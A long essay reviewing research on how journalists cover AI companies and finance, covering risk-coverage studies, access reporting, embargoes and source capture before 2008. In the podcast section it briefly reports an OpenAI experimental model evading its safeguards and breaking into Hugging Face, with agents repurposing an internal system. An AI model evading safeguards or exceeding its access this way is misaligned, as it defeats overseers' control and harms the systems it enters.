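Piper and Pearman doubt that North American journalists are especially alarmed by AI, and think they are gloomier in general. About 41% of the North American comparison articles were negative, a higher share than for AI articles. Adjusting for each article's negativity shrank the gap in cautionary morals from 15.1 points to 5.0.

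The adjustment for negativity is not fully convincing, because both versions of the question that the researchers print asked the models how the story represented AI. A story that warns about AI is likely to count as negative simply because it warns, so the adjustment removes some of the caution that the researchers wanted to explain. The question also makes little sense for a comparison article that barely mentions AI. The main result, that North American coverage of AI is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, doesn't depend on the adjustment or the comparison.

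North American articles were most negative about AI in politics, followed by media, entertainment and law. They were generally more positive about AI in health care, retail, finance and semiconductors. A reader could therefore see many alarming stories about election deepfakes and still get a mostly positive account of the companies selling AI chips.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three leading US dailies, had similar findings. It found a mostly cautious tone and more interest in everyday uses of AI than in speculation about its future. But the tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or vendors. This is the most direct evidence that sources and tone are correlated. It doesn't show that the sources caused the tone, since a reporter writing a short, friendly item about a new product may see no need to call anyone else.

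Both sides can be right, because an article can follow the industry and still be gloomy. Lüders and colleagues illustrate their coding with a piece from the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, which reported a warning from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He said on Twitter that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and could mislead people about how good it was.

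### Which dangers the articles mention

Two studies by the same researchers show which AI risks reach the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. The researchers searched for online articles in English that used any of 40 AI terms and were able to download 31,252. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect of AI in 12,385 of them, or about 40%, another sign that bad news about AI isn't scarce. The model then sorted those effects into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. On 300 examples that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

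The four risk categories below show how much countries differed. Each figure is the share of a country's articles on AI's negative effects that mentioned that risk, and an article could mention more than one.

| Risk | South Africa | US | UK | Australia | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality, economic and environmental harm | 44.6% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 34.5% | 28.9% | 25.1% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 32.5% | 31.1% | 38.0% | 38.6% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
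| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.2% | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.5% | 15.5% | 25.9% |
| False information | 18.9% | 19.5% | 18.4% | 21.9% | 16.4% | 15.4% |

Harms from relying too much on AI, or from people losing control over their own decisions, got the least attention everywhere, at 9.3% overall.

Within the United States, the researchers compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles and left-wing outlets in 24.9%, but they were often describing different things. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT leaned against conservatives because it had learned from Wikipedia. Left-wing outlets described mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and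 the wrongful arrest of Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition tool flagged her as a carjacking suspect. The right-wing share comes from only about 460 articles, but the pattern differs from British coverage in 2018, when left-leaning outlets were the ones that stressed discrimination.

The second study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), was broader but less precise. It analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries, all of which mentioned some negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6% raised risks to society, mainly economic harm and the use of AI to deceive people, and 32.9% raised legal problems such as privacy and discrimination. Threats to human survival, including loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.2%, and environmental damage in 1.9%. Outlets at either political extreme reported more risks than those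 in the centre. GPT-4o, which classified the articles, scored only 0.60 on this larger set of twelve categories, so the researchers kept only the six in which it had caught at least 70% of the relevant cases.

Both samples underrepresent newspapers that charge for access. In the six-country study, the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had found, partly because of paywalls. This gap matters less for a survey of topics than for a search for investigations, which would have to include subscription papers such as *The Wall Street Journal*.

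### Why a gloomy article can leave a company alone

Under any of these coding schemes, *Fortune*'s 2004 article on whether the housing boom was over would probably count as cautionary or as a report of economic risk. So would an investigation of New Century's loans, although only the investigation would have shown readers what a lender was doing.

The AI studies have the same limitation. Piper and Pearman classified a moral as cautionary if at least one of its keywords was on a list of thirteen, including "accountability", "prudence", "safety" and "trust". Both an exposé of a company that hid its test results and a column telling parents to be careful with chatbots could therefore count as cautionary. The list omits "greed" and "exploitation", though they come closest to an accusation of wrongdoing.

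Allaham and colleagues sorted articles by type of harm, which creates the same problem. In both papers they credit investigative reporters with exposing COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. Their six-country study would put an investigation like that in the same category as the complaint about Gemini's images of the founding fathers. Their 27-country study had a category for risks involving structure and power, where articles about a dominant company might have gone, but GPT-4o classified that category poorly, so they left it out of the results.

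*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined how *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* assigned responsibility for the ethical problems of generative AI, and found that articles attributed it to society more often than to individuals. For a study of accountability, the more important distinction is whether an article scrutinizes a particular company. An article that holds society responsible might blame one company's decision to release a product early, but it might also blame Congress or the whole industry.

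Counting sources doesn't solve the problem either. Mike Hudson's 2007 exposé of Lehman relied on former employees, so a researcher who classified speakers by industry could easily have called it an industry-led story. A leak from inside an AI company would raise the same difficulty. Lüders and colleagues had their coder note when a speaker offered information that only an insider could have, as whistleblowers do, but they used this to exclude such speakers from the expert categories because their study was about expertise. A researcher studying accountability reporting would look at those speakers first.

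None of this research separates worried coverage from investigation of named firms. *Disappointment or hype?* comes closest because it compares an article's tone with who was speaking. But an article can be sceptical and quote a company's critics without revealing anything the company had kept to itself.

### How to count investigations of AI companies

With some changes, Starkman's method of searching by company name would fill much of the gap. A researcher could pair the names of frontier AI companies, and perhaps the chipmakers and data centre owners that supply them, with terms such as "former employees", "internal documents", "lawsuit" and "safety testing". An article would count as an investigation if it described what a named company had done and included evidence beyond what the company had chosen to publish. That evidence might come from court files, leaked documents, former staff,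 people harmed by the company's products, or a reporter's own tests of a model.

Examples from the existing studies show how this rule would apply. Altman's tweet would not count, because the only evidence is the chief executive's own statement. Neither would an article warning that AI might "annihilate humankind" without saying what any company is doing. The Woodruff story would count only if the reporter had looked into the firm that supplied the facial recognition tool. The Gemini story is harder to classify. Reporters could reproduce the images themselves, but that is evidence of what the product did, not of what anyone at Google knew or decided. Researchers could reasonably code it as a product test, separate from investigations of the company.

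Coders would disagree about cases like this, as Roush, Moore and Starkman did about "Nightmare Mortgages". Neither mortgage study had its coding independently checked, so a study of AI coverage should have at least two people code the same articles separately and publish how often they agreed. The German study shows that this is possible but takes work. In a first trial, two coders scored 0.67 on a standard measure of agreement when sorting speakers by type of expertise. The score rose to 0.90 after the researchers refined the rules, but slipped below 0.8 in the final check.

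The reading is manageable if the sample is small. Piper and Pearman have released their data, which includes 2,403 AI articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Starkman covered all three outlets, and his team read a similar number of stories. The data would need additions because it stops in September 2024 and includes only articles in which AI was one of three central topics. That filter might have excluded an investigation of working conditions at an AI company. Asking editors and readers to send in missing stories, as Starkman did, would help catch some of these.

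A wider search would need software. The European Union's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) found 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025, far too many for anyone to read. A language model could pick out the articles that name a company and describe its conduct. People would then need to read those and a random sample of the rest, since GPT-4o did badly on the category of structure and power.

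Timing would be the largest difference from Starkman's project, because nobody yet knows which AI companies, if any, will turn out to have hidden something serious. A researcher would have to choose the companies in advance and count the stories year by year. Without hindsight, the test would be fairer to reporters, but the count could show only whether they looked, not whether they looked in the right place.

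The count would also need a baseline, which Starkman's list lacked. One could be the same outlets' investigations of drug companies, banks or social media firms over the same years. If reporters investigated AI companies as often as they did those industries, and more often as the companies grew, the parallel with 2004 to 2006 would be weak. If worried articles about AI became more common while investigations of the companies stayed rare, AI reporting would be repeating the pattern of the mortgage years.

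## Depending on the people you report on

Business reporters get much of their material from executives, who can stop talking to them. Critics often blame this dependence for the press's gentle treatment of Wall Street before 2008. Research suggests that reporters write less critically about companies they deal with often. It is much harder to show that dependence kept investigations of lenders out of the papers. The evidence about AI reporting so far consists of individual cases.

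### What each side gets

A reporter needs information that competitors don't have. *Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate* (Roush, 2018) describes a survey of 462 financial journalists by four business school professors. Most of the journalists worked at large outlets such as Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. Almost 80% called exclusive content very important to their job performance, and more than 60% said they were very likely to have private phone calls with a company's managers while reporting an article.

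The company gains some control over how news comes out, because it can choose the day and a reporter it considers fair, and get its explanation into the first version of the story. Neither side has to promise anything, because both expect to need the other again. The economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued in 2003 that reporters may therefore feel obliged to cover a company favourably in exchange for access.

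A critical story puts a reporter's access at risk. Almost 22% of the journalists surveyed said they were very likely to lose access to management after an unfavourable article, and more than half said the company's media staff contacted them after one. Nieman Reports' *Corporations Work Hard to Prevent Reporting* describes companies that kept reporters away from chief executives, shut them out of annual meetings and leaked their exclusives to competitors. Retaliation can also affect a reporter's colleagues. Talking Biz News reported that Disney kept entertainment reporters at the *Los Angeles Times* from reviewing its holiday films because it disliked the paper's coverage of its dealings with the city of Anaheim.

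Suppose a reporter gets six exclusives a year from one company and thinks a critical story has an even chance of ending them. By publishing it, the reporter would lose an average of three exclusives a year for as long as they stay on the beat. They could make up the loss by calling other companies if twenty supplied similar news, but most of it would be permanent if only three did. Rival outlets increase the risk, because the company can give its next exclusive to one of them and lose nothing. If every outlet ran the critical story, the company couldn't punish them all without losing its own way to reach readers.

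The survey measured what journalists expected to happen, not how often companies cut them off, and it came a decade after the crisis. Its respondents also had reasons to write tough stories. The published version, *Meet the press* (Call, Emett and colleagues, 2022), reports that journalists considered holding companies to account one of their most important goals and were more likely to write about a company if it was controversial.

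### Two pictures of Citigroup

Dean Starkman's theory of the press before 2008 starts from the same exchange. In the Columbia Journalism Review extract from his book, he writes that access reporting covers what powerful people say, while accountability reporting covers what they do. Because the two kinds of reporters talk to different people, they can describe the same firm very differently.

Starkman's example is Citigroup. In 2003 Mike Hudson published an investigation of its subprime lending in the small magazine *Southern Exposure*. The seven-month investigation drew on interviews with more than 150 people, including borrowers, lawyers and current and former employees, and on thousands of pages of contracts, lawsuits and company reports. Hudson wrote that Citigroup was making billions by targeting "the consumers who can least afford it". Starkman contrasts this with profiles of the bank,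 including one that described its chief executive as trying to "make himself into a leader with vision". A profile like that can be accurate but leave out how the bank treated its borrowers.

Starkman found the same limits in critical articles. Reporters who criticised a Wall Street firm still tended to focus on how it was doing against its competitors and whether its earnings would hold up. Executives follow both closely, so a reporter with good access can cover them well. In one profile, the reporter presented the interview as a favour, writing that Goldman Sachs had agreed to talk "only reluctantly, wary of looking like a braggart".

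This can happen even when reporters are honest. Starkman told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that people respond to incentives. If the television network CNBC wants an interview with Goldman's chief executive above all, its staff will try to get one. Access stories are also quicker to produce and cause fewer fights, so a newsroom in a hurry will produce more of them.

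But the two accounts of Citigroup differ in more than access. Hudson had seven months and wrote for a magazine with no particular interest in share prices. The profiles ran in business publications, and the one Starkman singles out appeared about three years after Hudson's article. To isolate the effect of access, a researcher would need to compare two reporters who covered the same event at the same time, only one of whom had a relationship with the company.

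### The same merger in two newspapers

Xu (2024), in *News Bias in Financial Journalists’ Social Networks*, made this comparison using 651 corporate takeover bids between 1997 and 2016 that both *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* had covered, for a total of 1,302 articles. Xu treated a reporter as having a working relationship with the bidding company if the reporter had covered it at least twice in the previous year. Such reporters wrote about 27% of the articles. Xu then counted the negative words in each article, using a standard dictionary of financial language.

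Connected reporters used 36.7% fewer negative words than unconnected reporters writing about the same deal. Negative words made up only about 1.4% of a typical article, so the difference in a 500-word story is two or three words. Reporters were also gentler towards connected companies than in their other articles, so the result doesn't simply reflect cheerful people covering the same firms repeatedly.

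Share prices suggest that better knowledge of the deal doesn't explain why connected reporters were kinder. When a connected reporter wrote the *Journal*'s story, the bidder's shares did about 1.6 percentage points better over the next two days than those of other bidders, but the advantage disappeared after 40 trading days. Better information should have had a lasting effect. Connected reporters also quoted the chief executive more often and used more words such as "may" and "could".

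Xu repeated the test on 378 articles about companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of accounting fraud. Connected reporters again used fewer negative words, by roughly a sixth. This result is closer to Starkman's concern than the merger findings are, because it shows somewhat softer coverage even when the subject was misconduct.

Companies may also seek out reporters who already like them, in which case the friendly coverage would have led to the relationship. To account for this, Xu looked at companies whose only connected reporter had left for a better job in the six months before a bid. The reporter's move presumably had nothing to do with the deal, so any change in tone should come from losing the relationship. The effect remained but shrank to between about a third and two-thirds of the original estimate. Xu found only ten such departures, which is very few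 for a claim about cause.

Even if relationships do soften coverage, fear of losing access may not be the reason. Xu suggests that reporters may also like executives or share their outlook. Reporters who had gone to the same university as the chief executive used about 20% fewer negative words, though they wrote only 2% of the articles. This difference fits liking or a shared outlook better than a trade of favorable coverage for information.

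### Did it keep mortgage investigations out of the papers?

Xu's study doesn't test this directly. It excluded financial firms from the merger sample, and it measured the wording of published articles, while Starkman's complaint was about investigations that nobody published. A reporter who softens a merger story may have the same motive as one who decides not to look into Countrywide, but evidence that reporters do the first doesn't show that they do the second.

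The timing is a bigger problem for the theory. Business reporters depended on executives in 2001 as well as in 2005, yet Starkman found that the toughest investigations ran between 2000 and 2003. In 2002 *Forbes*, which regularly ran admiring pieces about executives, published an exposé of the lender Household under the headline "Home Wrecker". The *Journal* kept questioning Fannie Mae after the company's chief executive had summoned an editor to complain. If dependence on access was the cause, something must have made access more valuable after 2003. Rising bank profits might have done so by making Wall Street a bigger story, or reporters may have relied on access more because newsrooms had to produce more with fewer people. Neither explanation is as well supported as the drop in tough investigations, which Starkman's list documents.

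Other causes could have produced the same soft coverage. Theil (2014), in *The Media and Markets*, used data from Media Tenor, a research firm that had coded 324,844 reports on American companies from four television networks and the *Journal* between 2004 and 2008. Coverage of banks was most favourable in the first half of 2007, when dozens of mortgage lenders had already gone bankrupt. Theil explains this partly by the record earnings many banks were still reporting for 2006, which were public and which reporters could repeat without special access. Theil puts more weight on bandwagon reporting, in which newsrooms repeat a popular story about a new era because it makes good copy.

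In a review of Starkman's book, Usher (2014) suggested that business and journalism might have become too close, that newsrooms might have lacked resources, or that editors might not have been ready to look below the surface. She didn't choose between these explanations, and no one can do so with much confidence from the evidence.

The journalists' own accounts offer little support for the access theory. Hamilton, Norris and Kristof each explained what had gone wrong, and none of them described a bank threatening to cut them off. Reporters may not notice such pressure or may not want to admit to it, which makes the theory hard to test. Access probably affected which questions reporters asked about Wall Street, and it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the missing investigations.

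### Embargoes, early access and refusals

Access should matter most when few companies hold the facts and many outlets compete for each story, and both are true of AI reporting. Xu counted a reporter as connected after two articles in a year, and a full-time AI reporter could write two about OpenAI in a week.

Under an embargo, a company gives reporters information early if they agree to publish nothing before a set time. Before a model launch, this gives reporters time to read a long system card and ask about the test results. In return, the company gets a burst of coverage when it wants it, and reporters outside the agreement have to rush or publish late. If the agreement lets reporters show the material to outside experts, they can check the company's claims before publishing. Otherwise, the first articles will rest largely on what the company told them, and most readers won't read a later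 one.

Companies also let selected people use a model before its release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison published a detailed account the same day and told readers he had been using it for two weeks. That much testing can produce evidence that a briefing can't. But the company chooses the testers and can leave someone out next time, so an early tester has the same reason to be polite as a reporter who wants another interview.

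Researchers could measure the effect with Xu's method. Many outlets review the same model in the same week, and only some of their reviewers got early access. Comparing the two groups' articles would show whether early testers are gentler and whether they find faults that the others miss. Reviewers would have to disclose when they got the model, which some already do.

The best-known case of a refusal predates the current boom. Karen Hao profiled OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review* in 2020, and by her account the company then refused to speak to her for three years. She later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical book about OpenAI based partly on interviews with more than 90 of its current and former staff. Her experience shows that an AI company will cut off a reporter, and that a determined reporter can carry on without its help. It is weaker evidence about reporters who need a story every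 day, since few of them have years to spend on a book.

Companies outside AI do the same thing. Dominion, the largest utility in Virginia, declined to talk to some of the reporters covering it, according to Poynter (2022). But a utility has to file documents with state regulators and answer questions at public hearings, so a reporter whom Dominion ignores can still read the filings. AI companies face fewer such requirements, so a reporter who loses access to one loses a larger share of the available facts.

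### When companies don't need reporters

The exchange depends on the company wanting something from the press, and AI executives now have other ways to reach an audience. Kyle Paoletta's *Autonomous Agents*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in December 2026, describes a group of podcasts made by and for people in the AI industry. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. OpenAI owns *TBPN*, a talk show about technology and markets. Dwarkesh Patel, an independent interviewer with more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers, focuses on how the technology works.

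Paoletta compares how these shows handled two stories in 2026 that worried people outside the industry. One came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Politicians from both parties called for investigations. On *TBPN*, the co-host Jordi Hays saw the public's fear as a chance for companies to sell a remedy. Patel was more interested in how the AI agents had turned an internal system into a message board, and compared the agents to the army that Philip II of Macedon built for his son Alexander.

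In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on Twitter that people building AI sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. *All-In* responded within days with an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" Its hosts discussed whether Coxon was part of a campaign against the industry. One of them, David Sacks, asked what new evidence Coxon had brought.

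Sacks asked a good question. Coxon's tweet gave an insider's opinion of what colleagues believed, which by itself proved nothing about any model. A reporter would have tried to answer the question by calling Coxon, finding colleagues who agreed or disagreed, and asking Anthropic what it had done about their concerns. According to Paoletta, the hosts went on to speculate about who was behind Coxon.

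These shows also address a particular audience. Koebler (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad* that after the November 2026 elections, the *All-In* hosts tried to explain the "ornery mood" of the "bottom half of non-equity holders". The phrase separates people who own shares from people who don't, which is close to Starkman's distinction between the investor and the citizen.

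Friendly podcasts make it easier for a company to refuse a difficult reporter, because its executives can give a two-hour interview elsewhere the same day. But they also reduce what a reporter loses by being refused, because anyone can download the interview and quote from it. Paoletta and Koebler both wrote critical articles from what podcast hosts had said in public, without needing the hosts' cooperation. A recording doesn't help, though, when a reporter has a question that no one on the show asked.

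News organisations have also taken up the format. Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, hosts a podcast called *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, which has caused friction at the magazine (Tani, 2026, *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*). In October 2026 the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose started *Machine Gods* with the public broadcaster NPR. For their second episode they invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*, 2026). Like the insider shows, *Machine Gods* depends on guests with inside knowledge, but people whom a company has just fired have much less reason to protect it.

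### What access is good for

Reporters can learn some facts only from people who were in the room. A system card may say that a company tested a model and judged it safe to release, but it usually won't say who argued for a delay or how senior managers answered. Jared Perlo of NBC News and Rocket Drew of The Information, two AI reporters known for their scoops, appeared in December 2026 on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. Lawfare credited their work with helping lawmakers, regulators and civil society keep track of the field.

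Statistical evidence also suggests that good contacts produce better information. *The Hidden Face of the Media* (Li, 2015) tested whether the wording of 132,107 signed *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1995 to 2012 helped predict companies' earnings beyond analysts' forecasts. Articles by experienced or prize-winning journalists were better predictors than others. These journalists quoted more company insiders, large investors and outside experts, and articles quoting such people also predicted earnings better on average, while quoting analysts did not improve predictions.

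The advantage disappeared for journalists who repeatedly covered the same company or relied mainly on its managers. Li's measure captures what is useful to investors, and a story about abusive lending might be true and important without helping anyone predict next quarter's profits. Still, Li and Xu each found, using different outcomes, that repeated dealings with one company were associated with worse journalism. That is a warning for AI reporters, who have to cover the same few companies again and again.

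The case for access depends largely on who gives it. Starkman defines access reporting by its reliance on powerful people, and a junior researcher who leaks a safety memo isn't one of them. Hudson's 2007 story about Lehman also drew on sources inside the industry. Companies can punish a reporter by cutting off access to their executives, but they have less control over people who talk without permission. A reporter can therefore rely heavily on inside information without relying much on the company's goodwill.

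### Rules that newsrooms use

The simplest rule is to refuse conditions that give a source control over the story. In 2012 *The New York Times* told its reporters to turn down interviews if the source demanded the right to approve quotations before publication. Another rule is to tell readers about any conditions a reporter accepted, as Willison did with his two weeks of early access to GPT-5. Disclosure helps readers judge a review, but it doesn't remove the reviewer's wish to get the next model early. In AI coverage, it would be useful to disclose whether the company chose the tester, how long the test lasted, and whether the tester could consult anyone outside.

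*Shut Out* (Camarena and Grau, 2024), a guide from the journalism institute Poynter, collects other strategies for newsrooms whose sources have stopped talking to them. In an example from Poynter's 2022 article, a company's public relations staff told the reporter Lily Jamali that paying part of a settlement in shares was common. She looked up past cases and found that this was "simply not true". The company was reluctant to let its executives talk to her, so she questioned the chief executive at court and regulatory hearings.

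Newsrooms can also assign access and accountability reporting to different people. Starkman's examples of an accountability reporter, Gretchen Morgenson, and an access reporter, Andrew Ross Sorkin, both worked at *The New York Times*. Sorkin's unit broke news about mergers. Morgenson revealed which banks had benefited from the government's rescue of AIG, despite Goldman's furious opposition. Goldman couldn't hurt her work by refusing her a merger scoop, though it could still complain to the paper.

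The closest thing to evidence that changing the reporter changes the coverage comes from Xu's ten cases in which a company's friendly reporter left the paper. Articles about the company's next merger became more negative. An editor could get a similar effect by moving reporters between companies every year or two. The reporters would have less expertise, although Li's results suggest that experienced reporters lose their advantage anyway when they stay too long with one company. On a beat with so few companies, it may be more practical to keep the specialist and have a second reporter, with no ties to the company, write about its failures.

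The clearest success came when outlets acted together. After Disney shut out the *Los Angeles Times* in 2017, critics at other publications refused to attend its advance screenings, and four critics' associations barred its films from their awards. Disney lifted the ban within days. It needed reviews to sell tickets and could not replace every critic at once. An AI company that already reaches hundreds of millions of people through its own chatbot could hold out longer.

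## How reporters come to share their sources' view

Source capture happens when a reporter gradually takes on the facts, questions and assumptions of the people who supply the news. It can happen without bribes or orders, and even to a reporter who doesn't fear losing access. *From boom to bust* (Fahy, O'Brien and Poti, 2010) retells how Martin FitzGerald, who ran the business coverage of an Irish newspaper group, noticed it at a lunch in the 1980s for the new president of the Irish Stock Exchange. A tipsy broker told the journalists there, "The business pages are ours. We own them." The journalists insisted that they were independent, but FitzGerald walked back to the office suspecting that the broker was right.

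### How the questions narrow

A business story often starts in a press office. *What is financial journalism for?* (2008), Tambini's paper for the London School of Economics, reports that British companies spent £37 million on financial public relations in 1986 and £250 million a decade later, more than a fourfold increase after inflation. The largest public relations firm, Brunswick, came to represent almost a third of the hundred biggest companies on the London stock market. A reporter who covered several of these companies might deal with the same press officers for all of them.

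A newspaper business editor told Tambini that some company directors would no longer answer a phone call without consulting their advisers. A former public relations executive said that in a risky merger, the PR firm tried to play down the risks and keep up the market's confidence in the deal. In other cases, it tried to keep awkward matters out of the press.

Nobody knows how much public relations material reaches readers of financial news. Tambini quotes a *Guardian* financial reporter, Sarah Whitebloom, who said that 90% of financial stories came from public relations firms. A more careful study of 2,207 British newspaper items on all subjects found that 19% consisted entirely or mainly of public relations material, and that 49% depended on news agency copy, which itself drew heavily on press releases. Aeron Davis, a professor of political communication at Goldsmiths, cites the study in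 openDemocracy's *News of the Financial Sector* and adds that business was among the topics that relied on such material most. The true figure for financial news was therefore probably above 19%, but Whitebloom was expressing exasperation more than estimating the share.

Reporters know that a press release is one-sided, so they call someone who can interpret it. For a company's results, they usually call an analyst, who works for a bank or broker judging what shares are worth. *Financial news journalism* (Doyle, 2006) quotes a business news editor who said that analysts supplied "off-the-peg opinions and quick reactions". Analysts follow fewer companies than reporters do and know them better. But they also need those companies' goodwill, and one *Financial Times* journalist thought analysts had more to lose from a critical report than the paper's own reporters did.

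Reporters had even less choice of sources on mortgage securities. According to a review in *The Economist*, quoted in Roush's *Did financial journalists spot the economic crisis?* (2014), their two main sources were the bankers who designed the products and the agencies that rated them. Reporters could not reliably check one against the other, because the bankers paid for the ratings.

Readers also shape how reporters see finance. "We're writing for investors such as City fund managers," a *Financial Times* journalist told Doyle, referring to London's financial district. A reporter who wants to be useful to fund managers learns to ask what they would ask. Contradicting them also feels risky. One financial news editor told Tambini that journalists fear looking foolish, and that they think very hard before contradicting the market because its verdict is "by definition right".

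Davis studied 425 national newspaper articles about the media and leisure company Granada's 1995 takeover of the hotel group Forte. The articles cited 501 people, and only 2.8% of them, about 14, came from outside the City. Only about 30 articles mentioned how the takeover would affect Forte's 80,000 employees, and about 18 mentioned customers. The coverage could still have been harsh on both companies, since each side in a hostile bid has reason to attack the other, but nearly everyone arguing was concerned with whether the price was right.

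That was one deal, and takeovers are more about price than most business stories are. Still, it shows how a reporter can be tough on companies while leaving out most of the people affected.

### What financial journalists say about themselves

Davis believes that sources had captured financial journalism by the time of the crash. One of his interviewees told him that the national financial press was written "for the City by the City". Others who asked journalists similar questions got more mixed answers, partly because they interviewed different people at different times.

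| Study | Time of the interviews | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Davis, in openDemocracy | Two long projects, with the later interviews in 2004–06 | About 150 people, including journalists, analysts, public relations specialists and fund managers |
| Doyle | March and April 2005 | Journalists who worked or had worked for the *Financial Times*, *The Sunday Times*, the *Telegraph*, *Investors Chronicle* or CNN; Doyle also observed news meetings |
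| Tambini | November 2007 to July 2008 | About two dozen people in London and New York, including editors, lawyers, public relations executives and the head of the UK's financial regulator |
| Fahy and colleagues | After the Irish property crash | Eight Irish financial journalists |

Doyle, who worked in financial journalism and investment analysis before becoming an academic, disputes part of Davis's case. The reporters she met assumed that press releases left things out and took pride in exposing bad management, and much of their coverage was negative. She concluded that the idea of a deliberate pro-company bias was wrong.

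Yet her interviews also contain the best descriptions of capture in any of these studies. An economics correspondent told her that "we never challenge the parameters of the system as a whole". The correspondent's newspaper would examine whether a country had cut its debt, but not why it had ended up with so much. Another journalist described a producer who had written the headline "A step in the right direction" about an East Asian country changing its laws to join the World Trade Organization. The journalist said that plenty of people would disagree about the direction, and the producer agreed. The producer had written the headline without being spun by anyone, because the assumption seemed to her like a plain description of events.

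Doyle and Davis disagree less than they seem to, because reporters can be sceptical of a chief executive and still share the executive's idea of what matters. Doyle admits that she relied on journalists' own view of their independence. That is a serious limitation here, because a reporter who has adopted a source's assumptions sees them as common sense and won't mention them in an interview. Davis's newspaper count is better evidence, although it covers only one takeover.

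Tambini asked financial journalists what they think they owe the public and found no agreement. Some saw their job as helping investors make money, and a few kept a mental tally of their successful share tips. Others thought they should hold companies to account as any reporter would. Tambini argues that these views matter because newspapers rely on a few specialists, whose ideas of the job largely determine which stories get written. Journalists also told him that they had to know when someone was using them, but he found that most had given little thought to how public relations firms worked.

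Dean Starkman, whom Tambini interviewed, took the argument further in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What Is Financial Journalism For?* (2009). He wrote that reporters who put investors first are likely to fail investors too, because persistent reporting on abusive lending would have given investors the long-term warning they lacked. That holds for mortgages but not for every kind of misconduct, since a company can treat customers badly for years without its shareholders losing money.

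The Irish journalists spoke after the crash, and five of the eight rejected the idea that they wrote for a closed elite circle. Another said that colleagues on the banking and property beats had seen their sources as "friends and allies" and had become advocates for them. One more remembered reporters who criticised the banks in private but kept it out of their stories. Those reporters had kept their own view and decided not to publish it, so an editor who wanted to help them would need to offer protection more than new contacts.

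One of the eight also said that reporters covering commercial property loans had found nobody outside the industry who thought the problem was as big as it turned out to be. But Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, had predicted the property crash in *The Irish Times* in 2006. The reporters could have read him in a national newspaper, so the difficulty was whom they considered a source. *Communication Scholarship of Financial Markets* (2014), a review of the academic literature, cites Davis, as well as Manning's 2013 study of news sources in the banking crisis, for the view that cosy relations with financial professionals stifle critical stories.

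### Sources who believed what they said

Reporters who guard against capture by their sources usually look for spin. *Press failings left public unprepared for global crash, say financial journalists* quotes two explanations from a London debate on why nobody had seen the crash coming. Alex Brummer, City editor of the *Daily Mail*, blamed highly paid professionals "whose job it is to lie to the press". The BBC presenter Evan Davis instead said journalists had made natural mistakes because they shared everyone else's hope and optimism, and he thought it would be strange for the media to take a view completely at odds with that of economists and regulators.

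Much depends on whether the bankers believed their own reassurances. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), reasoning that people who expect a housing crash will try not to lose money on their own homes. They chose 400 middle managers, such as traders and vice presidents, who dealt in mortgage securities, from the list of people who had attended the industry's main conference in Las Vegas in early 2006. They deliberately included more people from the firms at the centre of the crisis. Then they used public property records to trace every home each manager had bought or sold.

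For comparison, they did the same for 400 analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who didn't work in property. Neither group had any special knowledge of mortgages. If the managers knew a crash was coming, they should have sold homes before it, or at least bought fewer than the other two groups.

Between 2004 and 2006 the managers sold homes no more readily than the analysts or the lawyers. In 2005 they bought second homes, or moved to more expensive ones, at a rate of about 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Over the decade they did significantly worse on property than either group. In 2004 and 2005 the gap between managers and analysts was about four times as large in Southern California, where prices had risen faster and had further to fall, as in New York, although the Californian comparison involved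 only 52 people.

An obvious objection is that people buy houses to live in and to show off, so a rich pessimist may want a big one anyway. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* (2013) gave the example of a mansion belonging to the founder of Magnetar, a hedge fund known for betting against mortgage securities.

Cheng and colleagues tried to allow for this. They concentrated on second homes and upgrades because people can put those off more easily, and they compared the managers with other high earners. But the managers' incomes had grown faster than the analysts', which could explain some of the extra buying. Among managers and analysts from the same firms, the managers still bought more in 2002–03 and 2006–07, but the difference in 2004–05 was too small to mean much.

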